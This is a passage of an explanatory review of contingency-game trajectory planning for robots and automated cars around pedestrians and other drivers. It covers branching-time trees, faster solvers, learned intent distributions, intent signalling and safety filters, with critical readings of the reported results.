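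A robot can guard against this by adding the hypothesis that its model does not explain the person's behavior at all, but it also needs time to reach that conclusion. Bajcsy and colleagues calculated how long this would take with a simulated pedestrian in a bookshop, whom the robot expected to walk to the door. Starting from even odds, and with the pedestrian moving in the most revealing way possible, the robot needed between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds to become 90% confident that its model was wrong. It took longest when the pedestrian was in a cramped corner, where someone avoiding the shelves must move in much the same way whether or not they are heading for the door.

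## Where does the method fall short, and what has later work changed?

In both 2024 driving scenarios, the robot was unsure about the intent of only one other road user. A contingency game can include several people whose intent is uncertain, but it has one branching time for all of them, as if the robot will learn everyone's intent at the same moment.

### People who reveal their intentions at different times

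Suppose a second pedestrian is crossing behind the first. The car will know after one second where the first is heading, but it will take three seconds to know where the second is heading. If the plan branches after one second, it relies on information about the second pedestrian that the car won't have yet. Waiting three seconds to branch means planning a single course until then, which doesn't use what the car learns about the first pedestrian in the meantime.

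Lechardoy and colleagues replace the single branching time with a tree. If two pedestrians may each go left or right, there are four scenarios, and the car's first inputs are the same in all four. At the first branching time, the plan splits into one part for each direction the first pedestrian may take. Each part still allows for both directions of the second pedestrian and splits again at its own later time. These later times can differ because the car drives differently depending on where the first pedestrian goes, and how it drives affects how soon it can recognise the second pedestrian's intent.

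The planner estimates these times by applying the entropy heuristic of Peters and colleagues to one pedestrian at a time, treating the intents of the pedestrians already processed as known. It therefore needs an expected order in which people will reveal their intents, and it keeps that order fixed within each plan.

Lechardoy and colleagues extended the jaywalker crossing with a second pedestrian, who starts moving 6 to 10 steps late. They simulated 100 drives with each planner, using the same starting positions, intents and observation noise for both. A run succeeded if the car passed both pedestrians within six seconds and kept a safe distance, so a car that waited too long also failed.

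| Result | One branching time | Tree of branching times |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 66 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| Mean solving time per step | 1.72 s | 0.46 s |

In the 62 runs where both planners succeeded, the tree lowered the cost per step by 15% and the variation between successive control inputs by 26%, which means a smoother ride. The counts also imply that the single-branch planner succeeded in four of the six runs where the tree failed. This seems to conflict with Lechardoy and colleagues' statement that the single-branch planner also fails in most of the difficult cases.

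Both planners used a new solver, which stopped after eight rounds of calculation per step. The comparison shows that the tree helps when both planners use the same solver, but not that the tree planner is faster than the original method, which solves the whole game as one system. It also doesn't show how many of the 34 single-branch failures came from the plan's structure and how many from stopping the solver early. The planning time of 0.46 seconds is still more than twice the 0.2-second time step, so the car would have to act again before its new plan was ready.

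### Too many combinations to solve in time

A contingency game contains a copy of the scene for every combination of the agents' intents, and Peters notes that the solving time generally grows with the cube of the total size of the agents' strategies. With one pedestrian who has two possible intents, there are two copies with two trajectories each, or four trajectories in all. With four other drivers who have two intents each, there are 16 copies with five trajectories each, or 80 in all. That is 20 times as many trajectories, so at the cubic rate the game would take about 8,000 times as long to solve.

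One remedy is to solve the copies separately and then make the robot's opening moves the same in all of them. Lechardoy and colleagues took this approach from *Scenario-Game ADMM* (2023), by Jingqi Li, Chiu, Peters and others. ADMM is the alternating direction method of multipliers, a standard way to break up a large optimisation problem.

The earlier two-input example, with equally likely goals of +1 and −1, shows how the splitting works. Solving the two cases separately would give first inputs of +0.33 and −0.33. The solver instead penalizes departures from a common value, which starts at 0. With a penalty weight of 1.5, the two solutions become +0.17 and −0.17. The solver averages them to get a new common value, again 0, and adds a further penalty to each case in the direction it departed. The next solutions are ±0.08, then ±0.04. The added penalties approach a total of 0.5, the Lagrange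 multiplier on the contingency constraint when the robot solves both cases together.

Within each round, a separate processor core can work on each scenario. However, the scenarios agree only approximately if the solver stops early, and the usual proofs that it converges don't apply to games with collision avoidance. In some failed runs, the solver converged poorly when the car had little room to manoeuvre, and the car broke the safety distance. Lechardoy and colleagues also tried the overtaking problem with four uncertain drivers. The tree planner completed it safely but took a median of 2.14 seconds to solve each step.

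Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties*, get much larger savings by restricting the kind of game. They show that some contingency games are potential games, in which one function tracks every player's incentives. For the car and the jaywalker, this function is

P = Σ_θ b(θ) · [ car's own cost + pedestrian's own cost + cost of being close ],

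with each cost calculated for the trajectories under intent θ. If the pedestrian heading left changes their path, P changes by b(left) times the change in their own cost. A path that minimises P, with everything else fixed, is therefore also that pedestrian's best choice. The same holds for the car, so the planner can find an equilibrium by minimising a single function.

This requires every intent to have a probability above zero, because P leaves out a pedestrian whose intent has zero probability. It also requires the penalty for being close to be the same for both agents. The model can still represent an impatient driver, because the designer can give more weight to that driver's own progress, but it can't represent a driver who wants to close a gap that the robot wants to keep open. Peters's objection to optimising everyone's motion as a single problem, that such a model cannot represent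 blocking, therefore partly applies here too.

Huang and colleagues compared solving times for a car overtaking another whose target lane and speed it didn't know:

| Number of intents | Original contingency game | Potential-game version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.275 s | 0.006 s |
| 4 | 0.286 s | 0.009 s |
| 6 | 0.491 s | 0.014 s |
| 8 | 1.199 s | 0.042 s |
| 10 | 22.771 s | 0.059 s |

The new version finished within the 0.1-second time step even with ten intents. The researchers also drove small robot vehicles through a merge and an intersection, taking about 0.05 seconds to compute each plan. But these tests used a related game in which the robot makes a single plan for all intents, so they did not cover contingency plans.

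Schweppe and Schmuck built another fast solver, which replaces constraints with penalties and so doesn't need to compute Lagrange multipliers. On the pedestrian-crossing example from Peters and colleagues with a horizon of 25 steps, it took 0.006 seconds on average, while established solvers took more than a second. Its trajectories differed slightly from the reference solutions.

Both fast methods replace the original game's outright ban on collisions with a penalty that the planner can trade off against other penalties. Huang and colleagues also turn the rule that the branches must share their opening moves into a penalty. Neither group repeated the 2024 measurements of failure rates with its faster contingency planner, so it is unclear how much safety is lost for the extra speed.

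### Where the list of intents comes from

Peters and colleagues gave the robot a fixed list of intents. Instead of writing this list by hand, researchers can learn it from recorded traffic by solving an inverse game. They assume that the observed movements are the solution to a game, and look for the goals or preferences that would explain them.

Many inverse-game methods return only the best-fitting explanation. If a car has just entered an intersection, such a method may return only "straight", even though the car could still turn left. *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (Liu, Peters and others, 2024) presents a method that returns a distribution over the possibilities. One neural network converts the observed movements into a bell curve over a hidden variable, and another converts values of that variable into goals or preferences. The second network can turn the bell curve into a distribution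 with several peaks, so the result can include both "straight" and "left" without favouring something in between.

During training, a game solver turns the proposed goals into trajectories, which the method compares with the recorded ones. Nobody has to label the drivers' true intents. After training, the robot can draw possible intents from the networks without solving any games, which makes the method fast enough to use while driving.

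Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, added camera images. A turn signal can reveal a driver's intent before the robot has seen the car move. In tests that included the CARLA driving simulator, planning with the distribution was safer than planning with a single best estimate, and no less efficient. The images reduced uncertainty further when movements were missing or uninformative.

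Peters suggests using this method to supply intents to a contingency game, but the two are hard to combine. The learned distribution can cover a continuous range of goals and speeds, while the game needs a short list of intents, each of which adds another copy of the scene. Similar intents also disrupt the estimate of the branching time. Suppose the robot has narrowed ten intents down to two with almost the same target speed, each with a probability of 50%. The entropy of its belief is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, which is above the 2024 threshold of 0.25. The robot would therefore keep its plan unbranched, even though it could respond to both intents in nearly the same way. The tree of Lechardoy and colleagues doesn't solve this, because it separates different agents rather than similar intents of one agent.

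Schweppe and Schmuck instead derive the intents from a description of the task. A designer writes rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always avoid obstacles" or "eventually enter this room". Software combines these rules with a map of who can move where. The other agent's intents are the moves open to it in the current situation, so the list changes with the situation. The software also identifies which moves the robot must never make and which it must eventually make to complete its task, and uses these to set the robot's goal for each intent.

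They tested this on a TurtleBot4, a small wheeled robot, in a space with five regions. A person could ask the robot to enter region 1, but it was not allowed to be there at the same time as a second robot. Without a contingency game, the TurtleBot4 drove straight into region 1 and broke the rule when the second robot arrived. With the game, which it solved 20 times per second, it anticipated the arrival and went to region 2, where it could ask the second robot to leave. It then entered region 1 sooner after the second robot had gone. The test covered only one scripted encounter between two robots, so it shows that the planner can run on real hardware but gives little evidence of how well it would predict people.

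The method also weakens the original game's rule that a plan must respect the constraints of every listed intent, however unlikely. Some restrictions conflict with the robot's current goal, so Schweppe and Schmuck apply those that come from the task rules only when the belief in the relevant situation exceeds a threshold. The list now adapts to the situation, but it still contains only moves that the designer's map allows. It would not include a pedestrian stopping to pick up a dropped phone unless someone had added that possibility.

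### Acting to learn and to signal

Peters identifies two further simplifications in the dissertation's planners. They don't account for how the robot's actions will affect what it learns, and they assume everyone else already has perfect knowledge.

In a contingency game, the robot benefits from early information about a pedestrian's intention but doesn't try to get it, because the branching time is fixed within each round of planning. Suppose two opening moves score equally on the planner's objective, but one would prompt the pedestrian to show their direction half a second sooner. An experienced driver might choose that one, but the planner ranks the two equally.

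The game also models pedestrians unrealistically. Each hypothetical pedestrian responds as if they had seen the car's planned path, whereas a real pedestrian has to guess whether the car will let them pass. Braking early and visibly could help them guess, but the game does not account for this benefit.

Peters proposes working towards partially observed stochastic games, in which every agent bases its actions on everything it has observed so far. A robot could then choose actions to gain information or to convey it to others. These games are very hard to solve, and Peters expects progress to come from approximations that keep only the most important changes in belief.

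Bajcsy has worked on the signalling part of this problem. Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations*, a paper she co-authored, consider an agent that knows everyone's objectives among others who don't know its own. An example is a driver joining a motorway, whom the other drivers are watching to see whether they will push in or yield. The agent plans both the physical motion and the changes in the others' estimates of its intent. It minimises

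ρ₁ · (cost of its task) + ρ₂ · (error in the others' estimates),

where the two weights determine how much effort it puts into being understood. If ρ₂ is zero, it influences the others' estimates only when this helps with its own task, and nothing in the formula then requires the impression it gives to be accurate.

The others update their estimates by comparing the agent's actions with what they expected. In an invented example, the agent's intent is a number, its normal action equals that number, and the others move their estimate a fifth of the way towards each action they see. If the true intent is 1 and their estimate is 0, a normal action moves the estimate to 0.2. An exaggerated action of 5 moves it to 1 in one step, but may be a poor way to drive.

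Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the agent can shrink the others' error about its intent by at least a constant factor at every step. The proof assumes that the game has linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and that the agent cares only about demonstrating its intent. The agent's normal actions must also depend on every part of that intent, or the others could not learn it by watching. For more complicated games, Li and colleagues solve a series of linear-quadratic approximations. They tested the method on tasks such as two robot arms handling an object together and three vehicles driving in a platoon. They report better coordination and task performance when agents could demonstrate their intent.

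The uncertainty here is still one-way, as in a contingency game, but reversed. The robot now accounts for what others don't know, but has no uncertainty about them. Li and colleagues also assume that everyone knows who is uncertain and that the others' initial estimates are common knowledge, but a driver meeting a stranger on the road has no such information.

### Safety when the predictions are wrong

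A contingency plan guarantees a way to avoid other people only if they behave as predicted and the robot knows their intent by the time the plan branches. A 25-step plan also guarantees nothing about what happens after the last step, unless the designer restricts the states in which its branches can end.

In their review, Zheng and colleagues recommend combining branching plans with safety filters. A safety filter checks the robot's commands and changes any that would take it out of a set of states in which it can always remain safe. The monitor that Bajcsy developed with Tian and others works similarly, taking over when a collision is imminent. A branching plan can keep the robot out of situations where the filter has to intervene abruptly, and the filter's safe set can determine where each branch may end.

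The combination still depends on good predictions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a robot might, for example, treat another driver's intent as settled once its probability exceeds 95%, but warn that this rule is only as reliable as the method that produced the probability. In the 2024 planner, the robot becomes confident too soon if the designer overestimates how closely people follow the game's predictions. The review also describes contingencies as "known unknowns", meaning designers know what form an event could take but not when it will happen, so an intent that nobody listed falls outside the definition.

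Peters and Bajcsy have since worked on kinds of safety other than avoiding collisions, including in two 2025 papers they co-authored, which are listed in Peters's dissertation. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, with Kensuke Nakamura, is about failures that are hard to express as a distance between two objects, such as spilling a drink. Reachability analysis identifies the states from which a robot can no longer avoid failure, and a latent space is a compressed description of a situation that a neural network learns from data such as camera images. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, with Leonardo Santos and others, is about robots that revise what they treat as unsafe when a person tells them to.

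Formal guarantees are harder to get for such failures. Zheng and colleagues find that methods for physical hazards typically come with guarantees, while methods for hazards that depend on the meaning of a situation, or that differ from anything in the training data, rely heavily on testing.
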